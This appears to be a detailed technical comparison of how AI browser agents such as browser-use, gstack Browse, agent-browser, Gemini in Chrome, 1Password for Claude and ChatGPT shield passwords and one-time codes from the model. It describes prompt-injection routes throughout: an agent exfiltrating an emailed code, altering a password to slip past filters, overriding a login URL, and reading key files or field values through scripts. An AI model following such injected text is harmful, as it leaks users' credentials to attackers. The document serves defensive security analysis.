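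Grouping protects only the listed secrets. An agent that has logged in can also see invoices, messages and one-time codes, and an attacker could inject text instructing it to take them to another site. The documentation recommends a second setting, allowed_domains, which restricts the sites the browser can open, and cites prompt injection, jailbreaks and the model's own mistakes as reasons.

This would not have stopped the attack on Comet if the user's task had required both Gmail and Reddit, because the agent posted the stolen code on Reddit. Zunic also notes that the version 1.0 setting does not filter requests that an allowed page makes to other hosts, such as for images and embedded frames, and describes it as "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox".

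Embedded frames matter for secrets too, because a login or payment form may come from a different company than the page around it. Version 1.0 checks the address of the frame that receives the keystrokes. If it cannot determine that address, it does not type a secret that the developer has tied to a domain. Browser Use's hosted service applies a similar rule. Its documentation says that if a shop embeds card fields from the payment provider BigCommerce, the developer has to list the provider's host as well.

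### What the agent loses without screenshots

The filter works on text, but by default a 0.x agent also sends screenshots to models that accept images. Dana's username would be legible in a screenshot of the example page even though the developer had listed it as a secret. Browser Use's July 2026 documentation therefore recommends turning screenshots off with `use_vision=False`.

Without screenshots, the model has only the text description of the page. It cannot read a chart or a scanned invoice, and it may miss a pop-up that covers the button it needs to click. The developer sets the option for the whole agent, so screenshots stay off on the invoice pages after the login.

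In *I Tried to Get an AI Agent to Post a Blog*, Dwyer, a software engineer and technical writer, describes a real login with these settings. Dwyer wanted an agent to publish a WordPress post without any password reaching a model. 1Password supplied the credentials when the script started, and browser-use ran OpenAI's GPT-4o with screenshots off. The agent published the post in about 15 model calls and recognised its success from the words "Post published" in the page's text. However, the library's "judge", a further model call that assesses each run, marked the result as uncertain because it had no screenshots to check. One successful setup on one site is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed without images.

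The older documentation advises against using sensitive_data for login credentials. It recommends that the developer log in beforehand, save the cookies to a file and start the agent with those cookies. The agent then has no password to type, so screenshots cannot show a password it has just typed. But the cookie file may give access to the account, so the developer has to protect it like a password.

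### The unfiltered history of 2025

For almost three months in 2025, real values could reach the model even if the developer had followed all of this advice. Aikido's *browser-use is vulnerable to Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor* (2025) describes the defect, which affected versions 0.7.8 to 0.11.0.

With each new page, the library sends the model a description of the agent's past actions and their results. In the affected versions, the library did not filter this description. If it recorded the result of the third step in the table as "typed Tern-Quay-58 into Password", the next message would contain the placeholder in the page text but the password in the history.

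Aikido, a security company, rated the defect a medium risk. Its notice describes an attacker who gets the agent to perform an action that returns sensitive data, which then enters the chat history. But even without an attacker, the password would reach the company that runs the model if the result of an ordinary action repeated it.

According to the release dates on Zunic's page, version 0.7.8 came out on 17 September 2025 and the fixed version, 0.11.1, came out 86 days later, on 12 December. The affected range included 17 regular releases. Aikido published its notice on 15 December, before the defect had a CVE.

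WebKit made a similar mistake with aria-labelledby, where one function used the raw value that the browser masked elsewhere. Upgrading fixes the library but does not delete passwords from conversations a model provider has already stored. Developers who used real credentials with an affected version would be safer changing them.

### What version 1.0 redacts, and what it does not

The July 2026 documentation explains the filter in two short steps and says that the model "only sees placeholders". Browser Use's documentation for version 1.0 is more cautious. It lists where the library redacts secrets, adds "Nothing else is redacted", and warns that the design is not a sandbox.

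The caution reflects a change in how the agent works. In version 1.0, the model writes Python code, and the library runs it and returns the output to the model. Browser Use took the same approach in version 3.0 of its command-line tool, which gives agents Python "instead of a fixed menu of browser actions", and reported its highest accuracy yet for that release.

To enter a password, the model now writes `type_secret('x_password')`. The real value is in the same process that runs the model's code, so that code can read it. In the July description, the library inserted the value only after the model had replied.

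The new filter also recognises a secret that has been encoded in Base64, hexadecimal or URL format, changed between upper and lower case, or written backwards. It would therefore catch the encoded password in the "Stay signed in" link, which a search for the plain text misses. But no list can cover every way of altering a string. If injected text got the model to print the password with a dot after every letter, the output would begin "T.e.r.n." and match none of the listed forms. Version 1.0 therefore protects better against accidental leaks, but only weakly against a manipulated model.

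The documentation and Zunic's page describe several other ways for a secret to get out:

- **Screenshots.** The library does not paint over secrets in images. The judge also receives the last few screenshots unredacted unless the developer turns off vision or the judge.
- **Files.** The library redacts files that the agent saves with the built-in checkpoint function, but not files that the model's own code writes.
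- **Values read back by script.** The model's code can run JavaScript in the page and read a field after the library has filled it in, although the filter should still catch a listed value that the code returns unchanged.
- **The live view.** By default, the browser runs on the company's servers, and the library prints a link to a live view of it. Anyone with the link can watch what the agent types and can control the browser.
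- **The rest of the computer.** The model's code can read any file that the user can read, and the environment variables of other processes. Dwyer's script received the WordPress password as an environment variable, so the same setup under version 1.0 would leave it within reach of the model's code.

For untrusted tasks, the company recommends a container or a virtual machine. This limits what the code can reach on the computer, but the code could still read any secrets the developer passes into the container.

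Version 1.0 also partly solves the problem of one-time codes. Authenticator apps compute these codes from a fixed secret, called a seed, which a developer can list in advance. If the secret's name ends in `bu_2fa_code`, the library computes the current code and types that instead of the seed. This would work for Dana if the code came from an authenticator app, but not if it came by text message.

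Developers who upgrade to version 1.0 have to change their prompts and code, because it no longer substitutes secrets for the old tags. If the model's code tries to send an old tag to a page, the library raises an error and types nothing, so a failed substitution is easier to notice than in 0.x.

The hosted service also uses aliases in place of credentials in the task, but according to its documentation these "do not guarantee that the agent cannot see the value". Once the service has typed a password into the page, an agent with access to the browser can read it there.

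### A password that nobody listed

If Dana had typed the password before handing over the tab and the developer had not listed it, sensitive_data would not protect it. In one of the 0.x tests, no secrets are listed, and the filter returns the sentence "My username is admin and password is secret123" unchanged.

Whether the password reaches the model then depends on how the library describes the page. A 0.x source file from Browser Use lists the attributes that the model receives by default for each element. The list includes "type" and "value", and the file makes no exception for password fields. The serializer, a separate part of the library that writes the final text, could add such an exception.

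Even without an exception, the list doesn't show what happens to a password that Dana types by hand. In HTML, the "value" attribute normally holds what the site put there, and typing does not change it. The attribute would contain Tern-Quay-58 in plain text if the site had put the password in its HTML, but might not if Dana had typed it. The list also includes "valuetext", which comes from Chrome's accessibility tree, where Chrome may supply bullets instead of the password. As with Playwright, only a test of the installed version would settle the question.

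Version 1.0 of browser-use normally gives the model whatever the model's code returns. If that code reads the password field with JavaScript, the model receives the password, Tern-Quay-58. The filter does not remove it because the developer did not list it as a secret.

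## gstack and agent-browser: command-line tools whose output goes to the model

Some models operate a browser from a terminal. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can run shell commands, including browser tools, and the software around the model gives it whatever the tool prints. Terminal programs commonly confirm each action with a line such as `Typed "hello"`, which tells a developer that the command worked. When a model runs the command, that line enters its context.

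These lines bypass any snapshot filter. Errors and warnings in agent-browser, a command-line tool from Vercel Labs, may also quote text from the page, such as the message in an open dialog, according to agent-browser's *Security*. If a site showed Dana's one-time code in a dialog, an error message could pass the code to the model.

### Five commands that repeated secrets

fredluz's report on Browse is issue 18 of gstack, a toolkit for coding agents by Garry Tan, who heads the startup accelerator Y Combinator. It traces the leaks to single lines of code in five commands.

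Four of the commands printed their input. `type` printed the typed text, `cookie` and `header` the values they had set, and `storage set` what it had saved in the browser's local storage. The fifth, `forms`, lists the fields on a page, and it included their current values. In fredluz's example, the output for a filled password field contained `"type": "password", "value": "supersecret"`.

The `forms` command could leak a password even if the developer made no mistake. If Dana had typed the password by hand and the model had then run `forms` to see what the page asked for, the model would have received Tern-Quay-58. Masking the value would have been easy because the command already printed the field's type next to it.

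The echoes look less serious, because the model wrote the command and so presumably knew the text. In a terminal, that isn't always true. A developer can store a password in an environment variable, and the model can then write the variable's name, much like a placeholder. The shell inserts the real value before Browse receives the command, so the model first sees the password when Browse prints it:

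```
ILLUSTRATION (invented values; the wording after the fix is approximate)
The model runs:
  browse type "$BILLING_PASSWORD"

Output before the fix:
  Typed "Tern-Quay-58"

Output after the fix:
  Typed 12 characters
```

The same happens with a token for an online service. fredluz's other example is an authorization header whose token Browse repeated in full.

### What version 0.3.1 hides

fredluz proposed that Browse redact the echoes by default and never print the value of a password field. If developers ever needed the raw output, they could request it with a flag, `--show-secrets`, that required explicit consent.

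Tan adopted the first two parts. Version 0.3.1 includes a fix credited to fredluz, with seven new tests, as Tan recorded in *write-commands.ts*. The description of the fix mentions no flag for showing the values. Browse now uses a different rule for each command:

- `type` prints only the number of characters.
- `cookie` and `storage set` hide every value, whatever its name.
- `header` hides the values of four headers: Authorization, Cookie, X-API-Key and X-Auth-Token.
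- `forms` hides the values of password fields.

Another command, `storage`, reads back saved data. It hides entries with names such as `auth_token`, as well as values that begin like a known type of token, even if the entry's name is harmless.

The rules that hide everything are the most reliable because they don't depend on recognising a secret. The other rules can miss secrets. For example, if the billing service used a header called X-Billing-Token, Browse would still output its value. `forms` misses the same things field masking usually misses, such as one-time codes in plain text boxes.

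The fix prevents only accidental leaks. A model that can run shell commands can also run `echo "$BILLING_PASSWORD"`, which does not go through Browse.

### Outputs that the fix did not cover

The five commands in the fix do not include `snapshot`, which describes the page to the model. An early version, which Tan published in *snapshot.ts* before the fix, takes its text from Playwright's ariaSnapshot function, adds a reference to each element and prints the result. It keeps whatever Playwright puts after the colon on each line, including a field's value, and has no check for passwords. With a version of Playwright that includes password values, as the 2024 code did, one line for Dana's page would read:

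```
@e3 [textbox] "Password": Tern-Quay-58
```

Later versions of Browse or Playwright may mask the value.

The early snapshot code removed some content for other reasons. Its `-i` option keeps only elements that a user can operate, which drops ordinary text, such as an email containing a one-time code, but keeps text boxes, and so would keep the password. The code also omits link addresses, so the snapshot would not include the Base64 password in the "Stay signed in" link, which Playwright MCP's exact matching missed. Browse's `html` command would still return it.

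Cookies were a larger gap. Version 0.3.1 also let users import cookies from their own browser, including Chrome and Comet, so that the agent could use sites where they were already logged in. The window for choosing cookies shows site names but no cookie values. However, Browse's separate `cookies` command reads the values back. On 30 March, mr-k-man (2026) reported in *fix(security): 6 browse bugs found via sqry semantic code graph* that this command printed every cookie in full, although `storage` already hid secrets. A user who had imported cookies to avoid typing a password could therefore still have exposed the account to the model.

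mr-k-man proposed the same rules for `cookies` as for `storage`. GitHub lists the proposal as closed, not merged, though Tan may have made the change separately. The same proposal describes a flaw in `upload`, which could send any file that Browse could read to a website. An attacker who manipulated the model could have used it to steal a file of credentials without any of them appearing in the output.

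In version 0.12.0, Tan added code to *read-commands.ts* for a live feed of the agent's commands, which the user can follow in a side panel. The feed has its own filter for passwords, tokens and sensitive parts of web addresses.

The same version has a "watch" mode, in which Browse blocks the model from clicking or typing and takes a snapshot every five seconds while the user browses. When watch mode ends, the model receives a summary with the last snapshot. If it ended while Dana was on the filled-in login page, the model would receive whatever `snapshot` reveals of the password.

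### agent-browser's stored logins

agent-browser has a command that logs in without giving the model the password. It works in three steps:

1. The developer saves a profile with a name, the address of the login page, a username and a password.
2. The model runs a command such as `agent-browser auth login billing`, which contains only the profile's name.
3. agent-browser opens the saved address, waits for the form, fills in both fields and clicks the submit button.

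The developer has to save the profile without involving the model. agent-browser's manual recommends piping the password in, as in `echo "pass" | agent-browser auth save ...`, to keep it out of the shell's history and the list of running processes. The pipe keeps the password out of agent-browser's entry in the process list, but a shell that records its history would normally save the whole line, password included. Piping the password from a password manager or a protected file is safer.

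agent-browser encrypts the saved profiles. Unless the developer supplies a key, it creates one and stores it in a file one folder above the profiles. Its file permissions keep other users of the computer out, but a coding agent usually runs as the same user as the developer. A manipulated agent with access to the shell could read both the profile and the key.

Before it types during a login, agent-browser rules out fields that have no visible size, are invisible or transparent, or do not accept input. Without this check, it could type the password into an invisible field that looks like a login field in the page's code.

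agent-browser also stops without submitting the form if the page replaces a chosen field or moves the focus elsewhere before the credential goes in. Focus determines which field receives the keystrokes. Suppose a script on the billing page moved it from the password field to a search box. The password would then appear on the screen as ordinary text, and the next snapshot or screenshot could show it to the model.

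Some login forms appear only after a click, for example to accept cookies. For these, the option `--no-navigate` makes agent-browser fill in the page already open. It first compares the page's origin (its scheme, host and port) with the address for the credential, and it checks again before filling in each field. A look-alike page on another host would fail this check.

However, the model can influence the comparison, because an address given to the login command with `--url` overrides the saved one. Injected text could cause the model to run the command with the address of the look-alike page, which would then pass the comparison. A list of allowed domains that excludes the attacker's site would prevent this, but the developer has to set one up.

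agent-browser also does not let developers combine that list with saved session state or an existing browser profile, because pages from the earlier session might run before the restrictions take effect. A developer who starts the agent with saved cookies, as browser-use's older documentation recommends, therefore cannot use the list, though it does work with the stored login.

The documented profile has no field for a one-time code, so `auth login` would submit Dana's form without it. Dana could type the code first and then have the agent log in with `--no-navigate`, which leaves the page open and should leave the code in place. A snapshot taken before the login could then include the code.

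### Whether agent-browser's snapshot masks passwords

agent-browser's documentation does not settle the question. Its page on snapshots lists options for leaving out empty elements, limiting the depth or describing only part of the page, but none for masking passwords. The sample output includes an email field with its type and placeholder text, and no field with a value.

The design of agent-browser suggests that an ordinary password would appear in a snapshot as bullets. The README for version 0.19.0 describes the snapshot as an accessibility tree. *Commit Graph* (2026), the change history of a modified copy of the project, adds that the snapshot code reads only that tree, including element values, and not the DOM's tags and attributes. If Chrome still puts bullets in its accessibility tree in place of passwords, as Chromium did in 2015, agent-browser would pass those bullets on to the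 model. But the masking would come from Chrome, and agent-browser does not guarantee it.

Even then, the model could get the password with one more command. `agent-browser get value` returns the content of a field, and `agent-browser eval` runs JavaScript in the page. The documentation gives two sample policies that restrict what the model may do. The stricter one blocks `eval` but allows the "get" group of commands, which presumably includes `get value`. A developer who copied it might therefore still let the model read passwords with `get value`, the simpler of the two methods.

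### What each tool protects without any setup

The table compares the tools with their default settings. The entries for Browse describe version 0.3.1 or later unless they give another date.

| What the model asks for | gstack's Browse | agent-browser |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of a filled password field | No masking in the early code, so it depends on Playwright | Probably bullets, if Chrome supplies them |
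| Value of the password field | Hidden in `forms`, but a script can read it | Returned by `get value` or a script |
| One-time code in a plain text box | Visible | Visible |
| All cookies | Printed in full as of 30 March 2026 | Printed in full |
| Local storage | Recognised secrets hidden | Printed in full |

Browse hides more of its own output by default than agent-browser does. agent-browser may do better on the snapshot, without its developers having had to write any masking for it. Once someone has saved a profile, agent-browser's stored login also protects the password better than anything in Browse's fix, because the model never needs to handle the password.

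agent-browser's developers chose this arrangement deliberately. The README for version 0.19.0 explains that the security features are optional so that "existing workflows are unaffected" until a developer turns one on. As of November 2026, the tool still places no restrictions on output by default.

The recommended production settings still let passwords reach the model. They limit the sites and actions available to the agent, cut off output after 50,000 characters and put markers around page content so that the model can tell it from the tool's own messages. A login page is usually far shorter than 50,000 characters, so the cutoff rarely removes a password, and the markers do not hide it.

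## Gemini in Chrome: password fields removed by default

Gemini in Chrome is Google's browser assistant. It answers questions about the tabs a user shares with it and can click, type and open pages. By default, Chrome removes password values from the page description it gives Gemini, whereas Playwright MCP, browser-use and agent-browser leave most filtering to the developer.

### From the page to the model

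Chrome calls this description Annotated Page Content. According to Chromium's developer guide *Annotated Page Content (APC)*, as of December 2025, Chrome builds it from the layout tree, which the rendering engine uses to draw the page, rather than from the DOM. The layout tree contains only what the browser renders, including text the user would have to scroll to see, so the hidden session token on line e6 of the example page should never enter it.

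The result is a tree with a node for each heading, link, form field and so on. Chrome can turn the tree into Markdown, a simple text format, and give each item a label such as {#5}. To click an item, Gemini returns its label, and Chrome looks for the matching element. Because the page may have changed, Chrome checks that the element's type, location and, if needed, text still match before acting.

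The fullest account of this system is DEJAN's *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, from July 2026. DEJAN, an agency that helps brands appear in AI answers, read Chromium's source code and then asked Gemini to repeat the input it had received. Chrome extracted 471 nodes from DEJAN's home page and passed 198 of them to Gemini. Gemini's reply is weak evidence by itself because a model can misreport its input, but the Markdown it returned matches the format in Chromium's guide.

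DEJAN reports that Chrome removes passwords while it walks through the page, before any other code turns the tree into text. The order matters because Chrome can turn the same tree into Markdown, plain text, cleaned-up HTML, JSON or short passages. If each output had its own filter, a mistake in one would be enough to leak a password. WebKit's aria-labelledby flaw and browser-use's unfiltered history each came from an output that the masking missed.

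Chrome can send more than the annotated tree. As of June 2026, the page data format defined in Chromium (2023) also included fields for the page's plain text, its accessibility tree, a screenshot and a PDF. Filtering the annotated tree does not filter these. The browser's older masking applies to the accessibility tree, but a screenshot needs to be masked separately.

### What counts as a password

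DEJAN lists three kinds of field whose values Chrome withholds:

- fields of type "password";
- fields whose text the site obscures with the style setting `-webkit-text-security`, which draws solid shapes in place of letters;
- fields that were of type "password" at any time, even if their type is now "text".

The rule about a field's past defeats the "Show password" button, which gets around a filter that looks only at the current type:

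| Dana's password field | Current type | Filter that checks the current type | Chrome's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the click | password | Withheld | Withheld |
| After the click | text | Tern-Quay-58 | Withheld |

An agent misled by injected text, as in *Mind the Web*, could still click the button, but the next tree would not contain the password, regardless of who clicked.

Chromium's documents are inconsistent on this point. The December 2025 guide states twice that Chrome omits password values unless the user has made them visible on the page. Under that rule, a click on "Show password" would expose the password Tern-Quay-58 to the model, and Chrome would need a way to tell Dana's click from the agent's.

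The source code supports DEJAN. Chromium's data format gives the reason for withholding such a value as the field "is a password input or was in the past". By December 2025, the Chromium (2024) code that converts the tree for sending redacted values for this reason, with no exception for visible text and no switch to turn redaction off. The guide probably describes an earlier rule and was never updated.

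The rule for obscured text seems to be newer. In December 2025, the part of Chrome that reads the page could give only three results for a field: nothing to redact, an empty password field, or one that is or was a password field. By June 2026, the format had a separate entry for text that a site obscures through styling.

It also had an entry for fields that a script masks. Some sites use an ordinary text field for passwords and have a script replace what the user types with bullets. Chrome recognises these fields because their value consists mostly of bullet-like characters. Even a masked value could leak the password, because a script may leave the latest character readable for a moment, as phones often do. A series of snapshots taken during typing could then reveal the whole password.

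A site can accidentally bypass the rule that covers former password fields. Some "Show password" buttons leave the password field unchanged and display a second, ordinary text box with the same contents. Because that box was never a password field, the model would receive the password unless Chrome recognised the box in another way. Developers of such sites can check by typing an invented password, clicking the button and asking Gemini what the text box contains.

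### A redaction decision for every node

Chromium's format gives each node a field for a redaction decision, so the model can distinguish a withheld password from a missing one. As of June 2026, there were nine possible decisions. One means the node needs no redaction, three mark empty sensitive form fields, and five indicate why a value was withheld.

On Dana's page, the decisions would look like this, assuming that Chrome uses every entry in the format:

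| Item | Decision | Value in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Username | No redaction necessary | dana.reyes |
| Password field before Dana types | Empty password | Empty |
| Password field afterwards | Is or was a password | Withheld |
| One-time code, if Chrome recognises the field | One-time code | Withheld |
| One-time code, if Chrome does not | No redaction necessary | 417902 |
| Hidden session token | No node | None |

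An agent that receives these decisions can see that Dana has filled in the password and can then click "Sign in". Unlike WebKit's bullets, the decisions do not reveal the password's length.

Removing one-time codes is the clearest improvement over ordinary field masking. Chrome finds the code fields using Autofill, the feature that recognises form fields so it can fill in saved data. Sites can help by labelling their fields in the HTML, but Autofill may miss fields with unusual or missing labels.

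A given release of Chrome may not use every entry in the format. Google generates the file in an internal repository and copies it into Chromium automatically, so the list can include entries that the browser's code does not yet support. In December 2025, the conversion code handled an unrecognized decision by keeping the content and logging an error. This is harmless if an earlier step has already removed the value, but if the conversion code was supposed to remove it, the value would reach the model.

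The same code could withhold payment fields that Autofill recognised, such as card numbers, but the switch for this was off by default in December 2025. Google can change such switches remotely, so some users may have had the protection anyway. According to a note in the code, work was unfinished on drop-down menus, which many sites use for a card's expiry date.

When the conversion code withholds a card number, it also drops every node beneath the field, because the browser may store the typed text there too. It has no similar check for a node's label and copies it unchanged, even though the label can come from aria-labelledby, the attribute behind WebKit's flaw. If a site used a password field as the label for a button, an earlier step would have to keep the password out of the label.

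### Painting over card numbers in screenshots

In January 2026 the Chromium developer Nan Lin proposed a change to hide payment fields in screenshots as well. The review, Lin (2026), in *[APC] Redact sensitive payment fields from screenshots using APC*, shows why hiding fields in screenshots is harder than removing text.

In Chrome, a renderer process draws the page, and the more privileged browser process manages the tabs and interacts with the rest of the computer. To describe a page, the browser process requests parts of the description from the renderers and combines them, as older Chromium code shows. A renderer can recognise a password field by itself from the field's type. To recognise a card number field, it needs Autofill's classification, which in Lin's change was available only in the browser process.

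The browser process could identify a field that held a card number, but it needed the field's position from the renderer to paint over the right part of the image. Khushal Sagar, one of the reviewers, wanted to wait for the outcome of another proposal that might make Autofill's classifications available in the renderer, which would let Chrome handle payment fields the same way as passwords.

Another reviewer, Aaron Leventhal, pointed out that if the position was missing, Chrome would identify the field as sensitive but paint over nothing and report no problem. This is a realistic concern because Chrome records coordinates for hardly any nodes in its default mode. Lin added an error message to the log, which helps developers find the fault later, but the card number would still be in the screenshot. A stricter design would discard the screenshot when a position is missing, which would leave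 the agent without an image.

The reviewers also discussed which fields to cover. Lin wanted to include every type of form control, since Autofill could mark any of them as sensitive. Leventhal was concerned about performance and noted that many form controls are buttons, which never contain a card number. Lin expected little slowdown because Chrome rarely extracts page content, but agreed to look for a shorter list.

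Text boxes and drop-down menus clearly belonged on the list. Christoph Schwering, who answered questions about Autofill, added that a field for choosing a month could hold a card's expiry date. Schwering also wrote that Autofill would soon stop supporting checkboxes and radio buttons, but would probably support them again later in a different form. Developers would therefore have to check any fixed list regularly against what Autofill can fill.

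The thread does not show that the change was merged, and the question of field types was still open at the last message, on 7 February 2026. Chromium may have adopted the change later or solved the problem in the renderer, as Sagar preferred. Until a test shows otherwise, it is safer to assume that a card number visible on screen can reach Gemini in a screenshot.

### Hiding whole pages on Android

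Chrome for Android has a related but simpler feature. If a page contains a login or payment field, Chrome marks the whole page as sensitive, and Android hides the page during screen sharing and recording. Chromium describes this as a protection against screen capture and does not mention Gemini. The feature works only on Android 15 or later, and it was off by default in the code as of March 2026.

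Hiding the whole page avoids the problem of missing coordinates, since Chrome does not need to know where the field is. But it would work poorly for Dana's agent, which needs to find the "Sign in" button and could not do so on a blank page. The feature also marks a page as sensitive when its fields are still empty, because it checks only each field's type.

Chrome has a setting that makes its password manager examine each form a second time, which identifies login forms more reliably. Chromium (2024) left this second check off by default because of "a potential performance impact". According to a comment in the feature's detection code as of July 2026 (Chromium, 2024), the setting exists only to find out whether the second check slows the browser down.

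Chrome also measures how long it takes to mark a page as sensitive after a form appears. During that time, a screen recording can capture the page. Similarly, a snapshot filter that depends on slow detection must either make the agent wait or send the page before the sensitive fields are identified.

The code includes no figures for the slowdown. The slowdown may matter less for an agent than for ordinary browsing, because the agent reads the page only once per step and then waits for the model anyway.

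### Signing in with Google Password Manager

Removing passwords from the page description would achieve little if Gemini needed them to log in, so Chrome can sign in with a password saved in Google Password Manager. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the agent first asks the user for permission, and the model "does not have direct access to stored passwords". Parker works on Chrome's security team, so this is Google's own description, not an outside test.

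The word "direct" matters, because after Chrome fills in the form, the password is in the page. Chrome's redaction rules take over at that point. If Dana had saved the billing password, the login would go like this:

1. The agent reaches the login page and asks Dana for permission to sign in.
2. Dana agrees, and Chrome fills in Tern-Quay-58 without passing it through the model.
3. If the agent needs another look at the page before submitting the form, Chrome withholds the value of the password field.

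Chrome's code also has a setting for how long the user's permission lasts when an agent enters login credentials or payment information (Chromium, 2025). One option allows this only once, so an agent that returned to the billing site a week later would have to ask again.

Parker also describes checks that limit what an agent can do after it has logged in. The agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as those for banking or personal medical information. It also tries to get permission before making a purchase or payment or sending a message. A separate Gemini model reviews each proposed action. That model receives only information about the action, not the page itself, so text on the page cannot manipulate it directly.

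An attacker could steal data without a form by using injected text to make an agent open an address such as `https://evil.example/?code=417902`, then reading the code in the server's log. To prevent this, Chrome lets Gemini open a model-written address only if that address is known and public. An address containing Dana's code would fail this check.

Google offers up to $20,000 for reports that demonstrate a breach of the system's security boundaries, Parker's term for the limits on which sites the agent can read and operate. The announcement does not say whether reports of passwords that the redaction missed would also qualify.

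### What Gemini can still read

Chrome's rules cover the contents of form fields but not the text a site displays, however private. In DEJAN's test, a user logged in to an online banking site and asked Gemini for the account balance, which it gave correctly. The correct balance is better evidence than Gemini's description of its own input, because the model had no other obvious way to get the number.

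The confirmation for banking sites might not have applied here, because Parker describes it as a check before the agent navigates to such a site, and this user had already opened the page. The result is also not a fault in the redaction. The user had asked for the balance, and an assistant that could not read displayed text could not answer most questions about a page.

But credentials can also be ordinary text, like the emailed login code in the attack on Comet. Many services display a new access key once, as plain text, so that the user can copy it. An error message could repeat a password. Annotated Page Content represents each of these as a text node, like a headline. Judging by DEJAN's account and the conversion code, Chrome does not search the rest of the page for copies of a withheld value, whereas Playwright MCP and browser-use do this for listed secrets.

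Gemini can also read anything that appears only because the user is logged in. On DEJAN's own site, the extracted nodes included an "Edit page" link that ordinary visitors do not see. The same would apply to draft articles, internal dashboards and Dana's invoices.

Chrome does leave out some embedded frames, which are pages from elsewhere shown inside the main page, but sources differ on which ones. DEJAN reports that Chrome replaces the content of every frame from a different domain with a short notice. Parker writes that the model does not see frames from origins unrelated to the user's task, such as advertisements. Chromium's format allows for a strict and a looser version of the rule. For a page on billing.example, the strict version would remove a frame from pay.billing.example from the page's description, while the looser one would keep it because both addresses belong to the same site.

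This can protect card numbers without any rule about payment fields, since many shops embed a form from a separate payment company. But if a site puts its login form in a frame from another company, Gemini may not see the form at all.

Page content may also be kept after the task ends. Under Chromium's guide, developers should not keep this data beyond the user's immediate task without explicit consent, and the team behind each feature is responsible for following that rule. DEJAN found that the whole session remained in the user's AI Mode history. If Dana asked Gemini about an email containing a login code, the code would soon expire, but an access key in the same history could remain valid until Dana replaced it.

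## 1Password for Claude and user takeover: signing in without the model

Snapshots don't need a password filter if the agent takes none while the password is on the page. Someone or something other than the agent then has to log in. Google Password Manager can do this in Chrome, 1Password for Claude uses a separate password manager, and OpenAI's cloud browser can leave it to the user.

1Password and Anthropic launched their integration on 16 July 2026. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, call the design "zero-exposure" and promise that passwords and one-time codes never enter the model or its memory.

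### From the request to the login

Suppose Dana has saved the billing login in 1Password and asks Claude for the latest invoice before typing anything. Dana has already connected the two apps, and 1Password has checked the Claude app's digital signature to confirm that it comes from Anthropic. According to 1Password, the login then works like this:

1. Claude reaches the login page and tells 1Password which site it wants to sign in to. It can add a short reason.
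2. The 1Password desktop app shows Dana the request with the matching login already selected. Dana can approve it, pick another login or refuse.
3. The desktop app sends the approved login to 1Password's browser extension over an encrypted channel. The extension fills in the form and submits it.
4. 1Password tells Claude whether the login worked, and Claude continues with the task.

Claude does receive the saved item's title, its username and the websites stored with it, so "dana.reyes" still reaches the model.

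Injected text on a page could have influenced Claude's request, so 1Password treats everything in the request as unverified. It shows Claude's stated reason as plain text, which prevents the request from imitating 1Password's own buttons. Dana could still believe a plausible but false reason, but 1Password fills a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it. A look-alike billing page would not receive the login even if Dana approved the request.

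A user can undo this protection by accident. If it doesn't suggest the right login, 1Password advises the user to edit the saved website to match the sign-in address. Someone who did that on a look-alike page would make the fake site a valid destination for that login.

An agent could also try to get around the approval by clicking the suggestions that 1Password normally shows beside a login field. To prevent this, the extension's "Agentic Mode" removes 1Password's suggestions and prompts from any tab that a compatible agent controls. It switches on automatically, even for users who have never connected 1Password to Claude.

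### The interval between filling and submission

As with Google Password Manager, the password is in the page once the extension has filled in the form. Chrome then withholds the value from Gemini, but 1Password's documentation describes no masking of the fields. Instead, Claude stops reading and tracking the page until 1Password reports a result:

| Moment | Password field | Does Claude read the page? |
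|---|---|---|
| Claude reaches the login page | Empty | Yes |
| 1Password fills in the form | Tern-Quay-58 | No |
| 1Password submits it and checks that the submission happened | Tern-Quay-58 until the page changes | No |
| The submission succeeds | Gone | Yes |
| The submission fails | Cleared by 1Password | Yes |

The documentation does not explain what enforces the pause. One browser extension cannot ordinarily stop another from reading a page, so the pause probably depends on how Anthropic built Claude's extension. If a bug made that extension take a snapshot too early, the model could receive the password. Field masking would be a useful second layer because it would hide the password in that snapshot.

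The pause also does not stop the site's own scripts. Some sites save half-finished forms in the browser's local storage. If the billing site did this with its login form, a copy of the password could remain after 1Password had cleared the field. 1Password lists scripts on the page among its accepted risks, because it cannot control what a site does with a password after receiving it.

1Password may not catch an error message that repeats the password. Cohen and Culea write that after filling in the credentials, 1Password checks that no secrets are exposed on the page. The more technical security page describes only verifying the submission and clearing the filled values. 1Password would catch the error message only if it checks the whole page, not just the form fields.

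1Password's threat model also excludes attacks by someone who already controls the user's Mac. An attacker who compromised the Claude app could make it send false requests, but the user would still have to approve each one. These details come from the companies' own accounts of their design, and neither account describes an outside test of the pause.

### When the user types the password

ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites using OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on a computer at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the browser worked only on public pages at launch and did not accept credentials. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the addition of sign-in to 25 August 2026.

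ChatGPT now pauses at a supported login page and shows the user a sign-in form. A second model first checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the site's address and the live page, then types the username and password, plus a one-time code if the site requires one. The form sends the credentials straight to the remote browser, and OpenAI promises that ChatGPT does not store them.

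User takeover keeps the password from the model but not from OpenAI's computers, because the browser that receives it runs there. With 1Password for Claude, the password travels between programs on Dana's Mac and does not pass through Anthropic's systems.

OpenAI does not explain what happens to the filled-in values if the site rejects them. If they stayed in the form, the protection would depend on how ChatGPT reads the page when it resumes.

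Takeover is a separate feature that lets the user open a link and control the remote browser directly when ChatGPT gets stuck. For the older ChatGPT agent, OpenAI promised not to capture screenshots while the user was in control. As of November 2026, the cloud browser's help page doesn't include that promise. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the user and ChatGPT can see the same page and that ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in, but it doesn't mention screenshots either. OpenAI may still stop capturing screenshots during a takeover, but users can't rely on that based on its current documentation.

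The omission matters for password changes. OpenAI also offers "dots", assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between chats and use the cloud browser. The user must take over from the dot for the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money", according to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). A user who changes a password this way types the new one into the page rather than the protected sign-in form.

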